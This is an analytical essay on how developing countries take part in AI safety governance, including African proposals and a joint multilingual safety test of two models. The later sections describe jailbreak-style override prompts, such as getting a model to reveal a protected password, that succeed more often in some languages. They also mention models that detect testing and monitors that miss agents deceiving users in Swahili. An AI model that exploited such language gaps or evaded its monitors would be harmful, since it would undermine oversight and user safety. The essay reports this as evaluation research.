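By September 2026, many more governments wanted a part in these decisions. In that month's General Assembly debate, 128 delegations raised AI, up from five in 2022, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). At a Security Council session on AI, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, objected to treating developing countries as "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke at the same session. Executives from both companies had joined a working lunch with G7 leaders in June.

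The same week, the United States and China agreed to hold their own talks. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). According to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

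The dialogue between the United States and China deals more directly with catastrophic risk than the recent summits did. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If the dialogue works, it will also protect countries outside it, as arms control between Washington and Moscow did.

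Talks between the US and China have so far been quick but vague. Two countries can agree faster than 193, but these two have yet to publish a joint rule. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement about the meeting mentions this agreement. Trump said both leaders favoured at least minimal safeguards but hadn't discussed what those would be, according to Czech outlet iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. The Chinese summary promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported.

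Elsewhere in Asia, the Tribune criticises Washington and Beijing for not saying which AI incidents would require a call on their new incident channel. The Cold War hotline of 1963, it argues, worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like. The Jakarta Post's *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own* (2026) adds that Southeast Asian countries will use American and Chinese models in banks and public services, but are not part of the talks and differ widely in their ability to test the models themselves. It calls for the region to develop its own safeguards. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, likewise complains that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed.

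The rivalry also harms other countries. On 16 November the American government tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Malaysia hosts such data centres and could lose investment because of a rule made in Washington for reasons unrelated to it. A larger forum would at least give its government somewhere to object.

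Trump and Xi may meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Trump said in 2025 that he would not invite South Africa, the only African country in the group.

### What a seat is worth

Podar, Baffour and colleagues suggest three reasons why a country might be absent from a summit: it was not invited, it lacked the staff and money to contribute, or the agenda did not cover its concerns. Encode, a youth organisation that works on AI policy, published their report, *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, ahead of the Paris summit in February 2025. The report's contributors included people from Bangladesh, Ghana, India, Kenya, Lebanon, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Uzbekistan.

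An invitation solves only the first of those problems. To address the others, Podar and colleagues want hosts to ask absent governments to comment after each summit and suggest topics for the next one. They also want AI safety institutes in rich countries to form long-term partnerships with new institutes elsewhere, through joint research and fellowships for officials and researchers. Governments would see safety reports before a model came into use in their country, and could call on foreign experts in an emergency. The report's five objectives cover these institutes, a moratorium on autonomous weapons, AI for development, human rights, and less bias against languages and cultures that models represent poorly.

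The practical proposals are more convincing than some of the historical examples. The report cites the UN's 2018 migration compact to show that agreements need broad support. But nearly every government took part in those negotiations, and the United States, Australia and several European countries pulled out. That suggests a fair process can still fail if powerful countries dislike the result, which is also the main danger for the UN's work on AI. Another example, the contaminated Chinese milk that reached other countries in 2008, shows why the world should care about rules in countries that export a product. For frontier models, the main exporters are the United States and China.

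Okolo and Raji want Global Majority countries to help originate agreements, not just observe the talks or sign finished texts. Kenya, for example, endorsed the statements from Bletchley Park and Seoul, joined the international network of safety institutes, and was a partner country at the G7 summit in 2026. Yet it is hard to identify a sentence in any of the resulting texts that Kenya is known to have written.

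Staff numbers partly explain this. Between 6 and 10 July 2026, the Global Dialogue, the ITU's AI for Good summit and a UN forum on the information society all took place in Geneva. One trip could cover all three, but a delegation of two would have missed many of the sessions. The Shanghai conference began a week later.

Preparing for international talks matters more than attending them. If governments at a future UN session discussed a duty to report serious AI incidents, a delegation that wanted to change the text would need to see a draft several weeks earlier. It would also need a lawyer to write an alternative clause and a technical adviser who could say which incidents the clause would miss. Bas prepared this kind of material for the negotiators of the EU's AI Act, and ILINA's fellows could do the same for an African delegation.

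This would be cheap compared with what the field already spends. Two officials and a technical adviser for each of the 48 African countries absent from the UN count would be 144 people, costing about $4.3 million a year before travel at an average of $30,000 each. That is less than 0.25 per cent of what the largest AI safety funders in Manifund's bulletin expected to give in 2026. For comparison, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI put the cost of a global fund for AI capacity of every kind, including computing power and training data, at $350 million to $1 billion a year.

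The African Union could start with a team of ten specialists in AI law and model testing, and lend them to any delegation that asked. Funding from several donors and African control over hiring would help keep the team independent. Its members would need to be free to tell a minister that a popular safety proposal was a bad deal for the country.

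## The African agenda for AI safety and the dispute over what safety covers

African delegations that want to change a text on AI safety must first decide which dangers it should cover. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams et al., 2025) is the fullest attempt to answer that question for the whole continent. Samuel Segun, of the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, led the work. Most of his 24 co-authors worked at African universities and research groups, though four gave European universities as their affiliation. The co-authors included Abungu, Adan and Wiaterek, so the group had people who had written about human extinction as well as specialists in human rights and development.

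The paper reviews existing studies, news reports and AI strategies, and presents no experiments or interviews of its own. It takes its three categories of risk from the International AI Safety Report of 2025, an evidence review led by Yoshua Bengio.

| Category | Risks in Africa | One of the authors' examples |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Surveillance, election interference, foreign influence, autonomous weapons, fraud, abuse of women and girls | OpenAI closed accounts that used ChatGPT to try to influence Ghana's presidential election |
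| Malfunction | Unreliable tools and bias | Maternal-health tools may repeat gaps in the data about southern African women |
| Systemic | Lost jobs, carbon emissions, water use, electronic waste | The telecoms company MTN introduced a chatbot to answer customers' queries |

Some of the evidence is weak. For instance, the authors cite 840 million cyber threats in Kenya in the last three months of 2024, but that total doesn't show how many attackers used AI.

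The African paper gives existential risk very little space. It defines AI safety as a field concerned with six kinds of risk from frontier models, with "existential" listed last, and later mentions long-term, potentially catastrophic risks in a single sentence. One heading includes the words "loss of control", which in the International AI Safety Report means that people lose control of an AI system, but the text under it is about drones, stolen military technology and terrorist propaganda. The international report also covers biological attacks, which have no heading in the African paper.

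At least one African researcher thought biological risk needed more attention. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) describes a webinar on the paper at which Darlington Akogo, of the company minoHealth AI, presented his work with a system called Moremi Bio Agent, which he had prompted, without safeguards, to design toxic substances. He warned that governments weren't taking the danger seriously enough. Someone would still have to make and release such a substance, which is much harder than designing it on a computer.

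### The figure of 26.8 per cent

Segun and colleagues report that only 26.8 per cent of the African states measured showed any concrete activity on "safety, accuracy or reliability". The figure comes from the first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, which Segun's own centre publishes and which covers 19 topics in 138 countries. The index's researchers looked in 41 African countries for government frameworks such as laws and strategies, government actions, and work by non-state groups. A country counted if it had any one of these. Eleven did, and only Kenya had all three.

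The standard of evidence was low, and the evidence for Kenya included a digital masterplan that called for a future national AI plan. But the researchers collected evidence only from November 2021 to November 2023, so the figure excludes later work such as South Africa's draft policy framework of 2024. The topic is also so broad that a country could presumably qualify with work on the accuracy of medical software, which makes the figure very weak evidence of how many governments were working on catastrophic risk.

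A later study shows more clearly what governments mean by safety. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read 35 speeches and statements by ten African governments and the African Union, along with AI strategies from 13 countries and the Union. They rated attention to safety as low in six of the 13 national strategies and high in only two, Nigeria's and Morocco's. Governments that discussed safety mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs, and said little about the concentration of power or increasingly capable frontier systems. The ratings depend on the researchers' judgement and on the choice of document. Ethiopia, for example, scored medium to high for its strategy but low for its speeches.

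### Five steps

Segun and colleagues propose an action plan with five parts:

- a policy approach based on human rights, with legal protection against harmful uses of AI and a say for the communities they affect
- an African AI Safety Institute that would test models made in Africa, study the region's risks and seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models
- public education about AI, through school lessons, free online courses and campaigns on how to spot false content
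- an early warning system for deepfakes and organised disinformation on social media, messaging services and radio, with tests in at least 25 African languages
- a yearly African Union forum, with a mandate of at least ten years, that would report on incidents, draft model regulations and negotiate jointly with technology companies

The institute and the forum could also deal with catastrophic risk, while the other three steps mainly address harms people already experience. The forum may be the easiest to start because the African Union's strategy already calls for a yearly conference on AI safety and security, but none of the steps comes with a budget.

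The rights-based approach depends on enforcement. According to the University of Cape Town's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025), Segun himself warned shortly before the paper came out that a law nobody enforces can give an illusion of protection.

Governments could also use the early warning system, which scans messages in 25 languages for inflammatory claims, to monitor their opponents. Segun and colleagues point out that many African leaders have a poor record of tolerating opposition. Having an independent body run the system and limiting it to public posts would reduce this risk.

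### The African Hub in Cape Town

The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security opened in September 2025 as a joint project of the University of Cape Town and Segun's employer, the Global Center on AI Governance. Julius (2025), in *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*, reports that the Hub planned three years of research, training and policy work. Jonathan Shock of the university and Rachel Adams, who runs the Global Center, lead the Hub.

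Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office fund the Hub through the AI for Development programme. Shock, Adams and an employee of the Canadian funder co-wrote the African agenda, so much of what has followed involves the same people.

AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025) gives the Hub two subjects, safety and security. Safety here means technical ways to make AI systems work reliably, and security means defending them against deliberate attacks. The Hub's work is broader than these definitions suggest. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) describes a major project on how AI harms women and girls, in which researchers and community organisations are building a register of these harms.

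Much of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security's training was still being planned when the Hub described it online. *About the Hub* lists a technical AI safety course, workshops on testing models, and places for 15 honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student.

Shock also worked on a paper closer to long-term AI policy. In *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) argue that most safety tests come from Western settings and can miss ways a frontier model could cause severe harm where resources are scarce and one failing service brings down others. They count a risk as severe if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost a country 5 per cent of its GDP.

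This definition takes account of differences between countries. In Kenya, 5 per cent of GDP is about $6 billion, a loss that would hardly show in American national accounts. The ransomware attack on Costa Rica would not qualify, because it cost only about half that share of GDP. A severe risk in this sense can still be far smaller than a global catastrophe, so the definition includes harms between the everyday and extinction.

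The Hub can do some of the work that Segun and colleagues wanted from a safety institute, but it is a university project with no government authority. In July 2026, Liz Orembo of Research ICT Africa, who sits on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy, was still calling for a regional institute under the African Union. Orembo argued in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026) that few of Africa's 54 countries could build one alone.

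### The proposal to the Africa AI Council

Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo had suggested a quicker route in their Brookings paper of May 2025. Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries, had just started an Africa AI Council to help the continent develop an AI industry. The researchers wanted the Council to set up a temporary working group of African experts straight away. The group would draft a common position on AI risks, advise the Council and represent it at international meetings.

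A permanent task force would then check whether models in use in Africa met safety standards, and would help countries set up their own units. Other experts had estimated that building AI governance in one country could take two years or more. Wiaterek and colleagues thought a shared body could act sooner and make better use of scarce experts.

The Council already had political support, so the working group would not have needed a new treaty or organisation. But the Council's purpose is economic growth, and Wiaterek and colleagues expected it to avoid heavy regulation. A task force there might struggle to tell a member government that a popular product was unsafe. An institute under the African Union could be more independent of the industry, but the Union, with 55 members, would probably take longer to set one up.

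It is unclear whether the Council took up the proposal. In September 2025 Research ICT Africa still described the task force as something people had called for. Orembo's plan ten months later relied on the African Union and didn't mention the Council. A small advisory group could have met in the meantime without attracting much notice.

### Model risks and deployment risks

Orembo, writing just after the Geneva dialogue, thinks the main international efforts measure the wrong things for Africa, or at least too few of the right ones. She separates "model risks" from "deployment risks". Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceive its testers or help someone make a biological weapon. Deployment risks arise when an organisation puts a system to use. For example, a credit-scoring program may exclude informal workers, or a welfare system may offer no way to appeal.

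A model can pass every frontier safety test and still harm people. Orembo cites a finding by the UN's scientific panel that machine translation had turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides". Such mistakes can kill, but safety institutes rarely test for them in the languages where they happen.

She also argues that many safety measures work only in countries with strong institutions. If a company in France admits a fault in a published report, a regulator or a newspaper may force it to act, but the same report may have no effect in a country where the regulator has no staff.

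Others object to the field's priorities more generally. In *A new writing series*, which introduced Brookings' commentaries on AI safety and the Global Majority, Okolo (2025) complained that discussions had concentrated on "speculative existential risks" and played down present harms. She wanted researchers to test models on African, Brazilian and Thai exams as well as American ones. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that the AI safety literature contains no attempts to address anti-Black racism.

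These criticisms apply more to the safety institutes than to the field as a whole. The International AI Safety Report covers bias and lost jobs, which is why Segun and colleagues could use its categories. The label "speculative" has also become harder to defend since the UN panel found that ways of controlling AI agents were lagging behind the agents' abilities.

People can want separate attention for advanced models and still take everyday harms seriously. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds that the most pressing risks today are crime, false information and threats to critical systems. It still recommends testing models before release, because the worst consequences would be severe and hard to reverse. If a lending program turns out to be biased, its owner can correct it and compensate the applicants. Governments learn from such mistakes, but they can't rely on learning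 from a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to respond.

Iluobe and Selvan add that these risks cross borders, so no African parliament could manage them alone. Work on everyday harms also wins political support more easily, since a minister who appears in a deepfake has an immediate reason to act. But the two kinds of work can help each other. Disinformation weakens democratic oversight, and a country with weak oversight is less able to resist a company or government that uses AI to gain power.

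Several of the people involved have both concerns. Orembo calls model risks legitimate and wants governments to take them seriously. Okolo criticised the focus on existential risk, and three months later she co-wrote the proposal warning the Africa AI Council that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

### Vulnerability and the word "existential"

Singh and Vale make a more radical argument in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry. They claim that people in the South already face risks from AI as large and as morally important as those in superintelligence scenarios. They think the field pays more attention to sudden, dramatic disasters than to slow ones caused by poverty and unequal power.

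Their theory draws on Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas, who study existential risk themselves. In 2018 the three argued that a catastrophe depends on how exposed and vulnerable a society is, as well as on the hazard. An earthquake that damages a few buildings in one city can destroy another city with weaker buildings.

Singh and Vale's examples don't support their claim about magnitude. They discuss autonomous weapons in Libya, chatbots that replace call-centre workers in the Philippines, and electronic waste that rich countries send abroad. All of these can ruin lives and some can kill, but none threatens the survival of a whole population. Orembo likewise calls some deployment risks "existential" because they cause harm slowly. If "existential" covers both a refused loan and the end of humanity, it no longer helps anyone decide which to work on first.

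### The same outbreak in two countries

Vulnerability can still greatly affect catastrophic risk. Suppose, for example, that someone uses an AI model to help design a virus, and ten people catch it in each of two countries. Until the government brings in controls, every patient infects two others, who fall ill a week later. The first country notices the outbreak quickly and responds well, while the second does neither.

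| | Strong response | Weak response |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks until controls begin | 4 | 10 |
| People each patient infects after that | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Total cases | 470 | about 61,000 |
| Share of patients who die | 2% | 4% |
| Deaths | 9 | about 2,500 |

New cases double every week until the controls begin. The first country has 160 new cases in week four, bringing its total to 310. New cases then halve each week, adding another 160. The second country has over 10,000 new cases by week ten, after which new cases fall slowly. Its outbreak kills about 260 times as many people as the first country's, and only the second country suffers a severe harm by Ireri and colleagues' definition.

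Most of the difference comes from the delay. If the second country had acted in week four, with the same weak controls and the same hospitals, it would have had 950 cases and 38 deaths.

Real outbreaks have shown a similar pattern, and not only between rich and poor countries. When Ebola reached Nigeria in 2014, health workers traced the first patient's contacts with the help of staff and an emergency centre from the polio campaign. Nigeria had 20 cases, while Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, where the virus had spread unnoticed for months, had more than 28,000 between them. Covid-19 also showed that wealth does not guarantee protection, as over a million Americans died even though an international index had ranked the United States first for preparedness in 2019.

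A weak response in one country also endangers others. If one patient in 1,000 travels abroad while infectious, the first country in the example will probably export one case or none, and the second about 60. People who care only about global catastrophe therefore have a reason to pay for laboratories and disease surveillance in poor countries.

The argument from vulnerability is weaker for the worst hazards, though, because the difference between strong and weak countries shrinks. Suppose each patient infected six people instead of two. The first country's controls, which cut infections to a quarter, would still leave 1.5 per patient, so the outbreak would keep growing there too. It would then matter more to stop anyone from making the virus. An AI system that escaped human control might be similar, since no country has a tested way to respond.

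These two cases explain much of the disagreement about priorities. If the milder outbreak has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, the second country can expect an average of 25 deaths a year. A safeguard on AI models that halved that chance would prevent about 12 of them, while acting six weeks earlier would prevent nearly all 25. With the more contagious virus, the safeguard would still halve the risk, but acting earlier with the same controls would only slow the spread.

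### What each side would pay for

The two sides could therefore agree on much practical work. The table is a rough judgement of what each would support, based on their arguments rather than grant records.

| Work | People most worried about advanced models | People most worried about deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Faster detection of outbreaks and cyberattacks | Yes | Yes |
| Tests of whether models refuse dangerous requests in African languages | Yes | Yes |
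| A regional institute that can test foreign models | Yes, for severe risks | Yes, mainly for local uses |
| A register of AI harms to women and girls | Rarely | Yes |
| Appeals against automated credit and welfare decisions | Rarely | Yes |
| Research on models that deceive their developers | Yes | Rarely |
| Protection of frontier models from theft | Yes | Rarely |

Some overlap already exists in Cape Town. The university's AI Initiative runs the Hub with aid money from Britain and Canada. It was also a partner in the Cooperative AI fellowship, whose funders included the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation. The organisers said in their Manifund appeal that they hoped the fellows' work would inform the Hub's research.

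Money for one kind of work often wouldn't be available for the other. British and Canadian aid officials would probably not have spent the Hub's grant on protecting American models from theft, and few AI safety funders would pay for welfare appeals. The present needs of poor countries are a stronger objection when a government is deciding how to spend its own budget.

The two sides compete more directly for people and attention. *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people*, a post by an African organiser on an effective altruism website, puts the number of people working on AI safety in Africa at no more than about ten, most of them alongside other work. The African agenda alone had 25 authors, so the organiser must have meant a narrower kind of safety work. A government that accepted the broad definition could truthfully say it had a safety programme even if nobody in the programme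 had ever tested a frontier model. Under the narrow definition, it could ignore a faulty medical translation tool as another department's problem.

A regional institute would face the same choice when it planned its first year. It could begin with tests that both sides want, such as whether a model will help someone attack a hospital's computers if the request is in Hausa. After that, its staff would have to divide their time between testing for dangerous abilities and testing for errors in ordinary use. The founders could reserve a minimum share of staff time for each and publish the results separately, so that a good score on one did not hide a bad score on the other.

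## Testing AI systems in more languages: the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

A safety institute needs a test in Hausa, and people who can judge the answers, to find out whether a model will help someone attack a hospital when they ask in Hausa. The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, launched on 20 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, aims to supply some of these tests. Urvashi Aneja, who runs the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, said many countries in the Global South were unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon and that independent organisations could fill part of the gap.

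### Members, money and promises

Digital Futures Lab founded the network with an AI centre at IIT Madras in India, ITS Rio in Brazil, the International Innovation Corps, and Segun's employer, the Global Center on AI Governance. The Global Center's annual report lists 15 members and describes them as coming from Africa, India and Latin America, but the list also includes a Malaysian research institute and the AI lab of Cognizant, an American technology company.

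Aneja announced five projects for the first year, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026):

- benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for AI in several languages
- a classification of AI harms related to gender, for use in a database of incidents
- guidance for governments that buy AI systems
- better methods of evaluation, starting with AI's effects on jobs
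- a study of whether AI tools give doctors and other health workers what they need

None of these is mainly about catastrophic risk, though the benchmarks could help with it.

At the launch, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft said her company would honour the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which India's technology minister had announced at the start of the summit, as Digital Watch's *Global South at the heart of India AI plan* (2026) reports. Companies that made these commitments agreed to share data on how people use AI and to work on measuring its performance in more languages. Chenai Chair of the Masakhane African Languages Hub offered a benchmark for African languages, and Amir Banifatemi of Cognizant offered free tools for testing and incident reporting. Banifatemi also pointed out that companies face no penalty for being unsafe, which is a reason not to expect too much from voluntary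 promises like these.

It is unclear who pays for the network. Abhishek Singh, of the Indian government's AI programme, promised support but didn't mention a sum. Crampton cited $50 billion that Microsoft plans to invest across the Global South by the end of the decade, but that money is for infrastructure. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras said there was not enough funding for safety work. He had heard of three similar networks, in Africa, in China and under the UN, and wondered how many of them a donor such as the Gates Foundation would want to support. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) describes a plan, also produced at the summit, for a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared store of tools and benchmarks. The Commons could duplicate some of the network's work.

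Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026) reports that by the end of May the network had sent a submission to the UN's Global Dialogue, asking for independent testing and more attention to the concentration of power. The network had also announced a Global South AI Safety Report, with a first edition due before the next AI summit, in Switzerland in 2027. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, had suggested such a report at the launch. A good benchmark would probably be more useful than either document, because testers anywhere could run it on each new model.

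### Why safety varies by language

Developers train models mostly on text in English and a few other widely used languages, and do much of their safety training and testing in those languages too. A model that refuses a request in English may not refuse the same request in Telugu. Researchers have found that safeguards are weaker in many languages with little training data.

A chatbot that understands a language poorly can also be dangerous when nobody intends harm. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example from Malawi, where a pregnant woman might tell a health chatbot that her waters have broken. The literal English translation of her words is that she has thrown away water, so the chatbot could miss an emergency.

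Testers can't cover every language. Africa has more than 2,000, and Masakhane is building datasets for 50 of them. Chair added that people in Nairobi and Mombasa speak very differently, so even a Kiswahili test may not reflect how Kenyans talk.

### A joint test in ten languages

The most detailed recent evidence comes from an exercise by government bodies in Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, Britain and the EU. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how they tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Cantonese, Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. Singapore's institute ran the tests, and Kenya's checked the answers in Kiswahili.

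The full English set had 699 prompts. Of these, 251 were attempts to make a model ignore its instructions, for example by revealing a password it was supposed to protect. Another 148 were about private information, and 100 each were about violent crime, non-violent crime and breaches of intellectual property. Some prompts were harmless, to make the mix more natural. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, though some languages got only part of the set. Many of the translations were done by machine, and native speakers checked the results.

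A third model graded each answer as acceptable or unacceptable and recorded whether it was a refusal. People who knew the language then graded the answers too, and their grade was used if it differed from the model's.

On average, 85.1 per cent of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Vij and colleagues don't reveal which model was which. Scores in most other languages were slightly lower than in English, and all were within about 10 to 15 percentage points of it. Mandarin and Japanese also scored lower, so the gap wasn't limited to languages with little training data.

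Safeguards were weakest against attempts to override instructions. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of these attempts acceptably. The Korean testers looked at 127 cases in which an attack worked in either Korean or English but not both. It worked in Korean in 98 of them and in English in 29. If the two languages were equally safe, chance would produce such an uneven split far less often than once in a million tries.

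The Canadian team found no overall difference between Cantonese and English. But its Cantonese prompts covered only privacy and intellectual property and did not include the type of prompt that caused the most trouble elsewhere.

English did worse than some other languages on privacy, trailing the best one by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. Because the comparison is with the best language, some gap would appear by chance. With 148 prompts, the 8-point gap could easily be luck, but the 14-point gap is less likely to be.

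The averages probably make the models look safer than they are in Telugu. Many Telugu answers counted as harmless because they were irrelevant to the question. One model answered in English more than 75 per cent of the time, and some answers were gibberish. A model that fails to understand a dangerous request gets the same grade as one that understands and refuses, but only the second will still be safe when its Telugu improves.

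The exercise has other limits. Most results come from a single run, and one native speaker graded all the Telugu answers. A Canadian team handled Telugu because India, where most Telugu speakers live, did not take part. It is also unclear which version of Mistral Large the institutes used, since they describe both models as having 20 to 30 billion parameters, while the published version has 123 billion.

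Both models date from 2024, so the results don't show whether the gap persists in the leading models of 2026. Newer models generally write better in less common languages, which could narrow the gap if developers have improved safeguards at the same pace, or make it more dangerous if they haven't.

### Where people and the automated grader disagreed

| Language | Answers on which the human and automated grades differed |
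|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili and Malay | 5% or less |

The automated and human graders disagreed most often over answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one example, a user had a lock of hair from a named man and asked about using it for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal and ethical concerns but explained what the test would need. The automated grader accepted the answer because of the warning, while the human grader thought it encouraged the user.

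The grader also made simpler mistakes, such as recording a Kiswahili answer as "no refusal" even though the answer began with "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"). People weren't fully reliable either. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. Vij and colleagues recommend using more than two grades and having people check borderline cases.

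Automated graders can still do badly in Kiswahili, despite its low rate of disagreement. *M-Prometheus* (2025) reports a different test, in which graders had to pick the better of two Kiswahili answers on safety. OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 46 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A much smaller open model trained to grade in several languages scored 95 per cent. Judging by the scores, the test seems to have had only 93 questions, but the difference is too large to be chance. A testing group in Nairobi could therefore get better results from a free specialised grader than from a well-known general model.

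### What translation misses

Translating a test can change its questions. One English prompt asked a model to "forge" someone's handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin*, which means "copy" and sounds innocent. A model that agreed to the Malay request might have refused an accurate translation. Another prompt asked the model to translate "Hello" from English into Spanish. The translator changed the word to "Helo", and the model refused because "Helo" isn't English.

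The applicable law can also change. A prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* was meant to test respect for copyright. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, under which Eliot's copyright expired at the start of 2016, so helping the user would have been legal.

Some Telugu prompts had been translated twice, from Japanese to English and then to Telugu, and kept any mistakes from the first translation. They also kept their Japanese subject matter. One asked whether a named pupil at a Tokyo school was Ainu, a member of an indigenous people of northern Japan. The model garbled the names and then refused to answer for privacy reasons, which counted as a success. Someone in Hyderabad who wanted to expose a classmate would be more likely to ask about caste, and the test didn't show how the model would respond to that.

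Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each language and culture, and suggest that developers use tests originally written in each language. But results are harder to compare across languages when the questions are written separately. If a model fails more often in Kiswahili, the Kiswahili questions might be more difficult. Testers could use both, with a translated core for comparison and a larger local set to find problems the translated questions don't cover.

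### Does language testing help prevent a catastrophe?

Testing AI systems in less common languages helps protect everyone, because anyone can use translation software. If a model refuses to help with a biological weapon in English but helps in a less common language, people in both Oslo and Nairobi can exploit the weakness. Rich countries therefore have a selfish reason to pay Kenyan testers to find it.

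A model's poor command of a language provides some protection, because a garbled answer won't help anyone build a weapon. But this protection is unreliable, because a model's safeguards can fail in one language while it answers fluently in another. When the institutes asked in English how to run an advertising campaign with a fake version of a brand's spokesperson, both models refused. When they asked in Telugu, both models replied in English, and one gave step-by-step advice.

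The joint exercise supports this argument only indirectly. It had no category for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and many developers add separate filters for those subjects, which might work better or worse in Telugu than the model's own training. Testing open-weight models also limits what the exercise can show about severe misuse. A determined attacker with an open model doesn't need to find a language in which the safeguards are weak, because they are cheap to remove, as Gade's team showed. The language gap matters most for closed models, because users can't retrain them as freely.

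The main objection is that language tests provide little evidence about autonomous or deceptive behaviour. The joint exercise tested one question and one answer at a time. A model that behaved well because it detected that it was being tested could pass in all ten languages. A model's performance in Kiswahili would also matter little if a developer lost control of the system inside its own laboratory.

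The same institutes have partly addressed this by testing AI agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) covers leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, and Kenya's institute again contributed a section on Kiswahili. Models acted as agents for people with bad intentions, well-meaning people who gave risky or unclear instructions, and well-meaning people whose requests would be harmful only if the agent was careless. These tests are closer to how an agent could cause serious damage, but they still don't check whether a model hides aims of its own.

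Language could matter more for monitoring agents. Companies increasingly use one model to check another. If the monitor misjudges Swahili as badly as GPT-4o did, it might miss an agent trying to deceive a Kenyan user or sending another agent instructions in Swahili. This is a guess about future systems, but testers could easily check it now.

The question also came up at a roundtable that ILINA and AI Safety South Africa held right after the network's launch. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026), Thigo dismissed the idea of an AI pressing a nuclear button in Africa. He is right that no African country has nuclear weapons, but a nuclear war elsewhere could still cause famine in Africa. Thigo wanted "existential risk" to include threats to democracy and social harmony, though he thought a few scientists should study models that go rogue. Shock called loss of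 control extremely important to study but was more worried for the moment about disinformation, because one person can now build an agent to run a campaign.

Testing AI systems in more languages is therefore useful against deliberate misuse of closed models but does little to prevent loss of control. Most of its benefits will be more ordinary, such as helping a chatbot recognise when a woman in Malawi is in labour.

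### What smaller countries need to run their own tests

At the launch, Thigo cited shortages of compute and of people trained to find models' weaknesses by attacking them. At the roundtable he said most African governments also lacked the expertise to hold companies to account, and that some of his colleagues in government thought AI meant ChatGPT. Okolo wanted African safety institutes that didn't depend on foreign lenders or donors, because companies were pressing governments to buy systems they couldn't evaluate. She also wanted better records of harm. When she searched existing databases of AI incidents for "Africa", she got results about African Americans.

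Shock announced that the University of Cape Town would share computing power with researchers across the continent through a new African Compute Initiative. This will help those who want to run or retrain large open models. But for tests like the joint exercise, people's time costs far more than computing. If a Kenyan team put all 699 prompts to a closed model five times, and each answer was about 800 tokens (pieces of words) long, the answers would cost about $70 at $25 per million tokens. Grading them at three minutes each would take one person 175 hours, or more than four weeks of full-time work.

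Access to closed models is harder to buy. Thigo said many researchers he knew who evaluate models have to do it from the outside. The table shows what each kind of access allows.

| Access | What testers can learn | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary paid account | Whether the finished product refuses harmful requests in a given language | Most people who can pay, unless the developer closes their account |
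| Early access with some safeguards switched off | What the model could do if its safeguards failed | A few institutes, including Britain's, by agreement with developers |
| The model's weights | How the model works inside and how retraining changes it | Anyone for open models, but almost nobody outside the company for closed ones |

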